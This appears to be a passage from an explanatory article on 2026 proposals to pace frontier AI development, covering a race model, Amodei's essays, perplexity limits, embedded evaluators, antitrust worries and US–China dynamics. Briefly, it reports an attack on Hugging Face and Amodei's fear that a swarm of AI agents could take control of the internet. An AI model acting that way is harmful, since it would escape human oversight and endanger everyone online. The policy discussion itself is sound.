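More labs usually mean a smaller gap between the first and the second, and therefore more risk. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information makes things worse. If n labs know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. Taking μ and e as 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

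| What the labs know | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

The risk is lower when skill matters more relative to cutting corners, a ratio represented by μ. When μ is 2, two labs that know nothing take every precaution, while two that know everything have a 42% chance of disaster. With five labs, the chance is 60% if they know nothing and 67% if they know everything.

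Real labs compete for many prizes instead of one, and nobody knows where the finish line is, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The result about information is still relevant to any plan for slowing down, because a lab that publishes its models' capabilities also shows its rivals how close the race is. But labs in the model can't make agreements. If real labs can, they would need information about whether their rivals are keeping their promises.

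### The proposals of 2026

By late July 2026, OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said that the labs might have to pace AI development to give society time to harden its defences.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In January he had thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, explains that the growing use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take control of the whole internet.

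Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators working permanently inside each lab, with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Labs and governments in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and finally the United States would coordinate with China. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits.

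Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all voiced support within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the whole plan.

Altman's promise is a small example of what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a good practice and competition pushes others to copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei admits a lab in second place can start such a race. This weakens one of the main reasons safety-minded labs give for needing to lead.

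Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, set out principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to:

- assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and not only before release
- submit to tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block a model
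- admit evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work
- stop at certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match

The essay gives no values for the thresholds. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had suggested measuring such thresholds by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In a post, he proposed that labs agree on a perplexity limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

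OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token would rise only from about 47% to about 50%. Such a small change could therefore matter a great deal, which is a reason to set a limit but also makes it hard to know where to set it.

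OpenAI calculates its perplexity score on its own private code, so other labs can't run the test on their own. Sharing may be possible, since Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft measured one of its base models on the same data and got 0.819. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has said labs' scores aren't directly comparable.

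A lab approaching a limit would also want its model to look worse than it was, the opposite of its incentive on a leaderboard. Outsiders would therefore need to check the lab's measurements, which is another argument for embedded evaluators.

Perplexity does not capture the gains from reasoning training, so a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost three years of progress. Labs that agreed to the limit could still compete for rank in other ways. It might restrict long-term research most, because Pachocki attributes OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. A lab could therefore favour limiting the pace of frontier progress without putting long-term research first, or the reverse.

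### Who gains from a slowdown?

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Others worry that heavy rules would keep out start-ups and open models.

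Amodei could be sincere and still benefit, so his motives matter less than who would set the limits. Labs that met in private to decide how fast to improve would obviously be tempted to protect their profits, whereas a public agency could hear from customers and smaller firms before setting limits. The second essay's proposal is better on this point than a simple waiver because it lets an agency set the thresholds and exempts smaller companies. A start-up would still face the full cost once it reached the frontier.

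The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports despite these ties. But a company that earns $200 million a year from a lab has a strong reason not to upset it. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the evaluators and collecting the fees.

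China is a harder problem for a joint slowdown. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). A delay of that length could use up the whole American lead if Chinese labs kept their present pace.

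If American labs slowed down, they might not keep their lead over Chinese labs. But Chinese labs learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down too. Mowshowitz thinks China is further from being able to advance the frontier on its own than Amodei thinks it is. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to widen the gap, but those controls also make an agreement with China less likely. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

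The US government didn't want to slow down either. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the labs their chips, also disagreed with it.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's shelved release gives his view some support, since it shows that a lab can wait without a treaty. But Amodei argues that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger everyone. Individual restraint works for faults that each lab finds and takes seriously, but it doesn't help if the least careful lab goes ahead.

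Some critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely.

### What labs had done by December 2026

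Anthropic has taken the most concrete step by delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and it may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

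Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait at least four times as long for much more capable models. He describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

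Anthropic's February policy would probably not have required this delay, since the company was only three points ahead of OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that the shares were up 8% at $99 as the news came out, although share prices move for many reasons and AI stocks had recently been volatile. The delay may also cost Anthropic less than it appears to, because the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October and may have had one of those to sell while it held back the next.

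Evaluators have entered the labs, but with less access than Amodei promised. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and OpenAI has said it will allow some form of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz says neither company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who can't see the most important training runs would be much less likely to catch a lab breaking an agreement.

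Several labs have also signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves, but they have not agreed on a common limit. Pachocki's post set no first limit or date, and The Vanguard USA found no sign in the post or in TechCrunch's report on it that any other developer had agreed to his proposal. In November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were still advising labs on how to avoid legal trouble if they made a pact, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei's law and Casar's ban are also still proposals, the first an outline and the second a bill.

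So far, labs have slowed down one at a time, for weeks rather than years. Anthropic's delay will be a better test of whether competition forces early releases if a rival takes a clear lead before January and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its safeguards.
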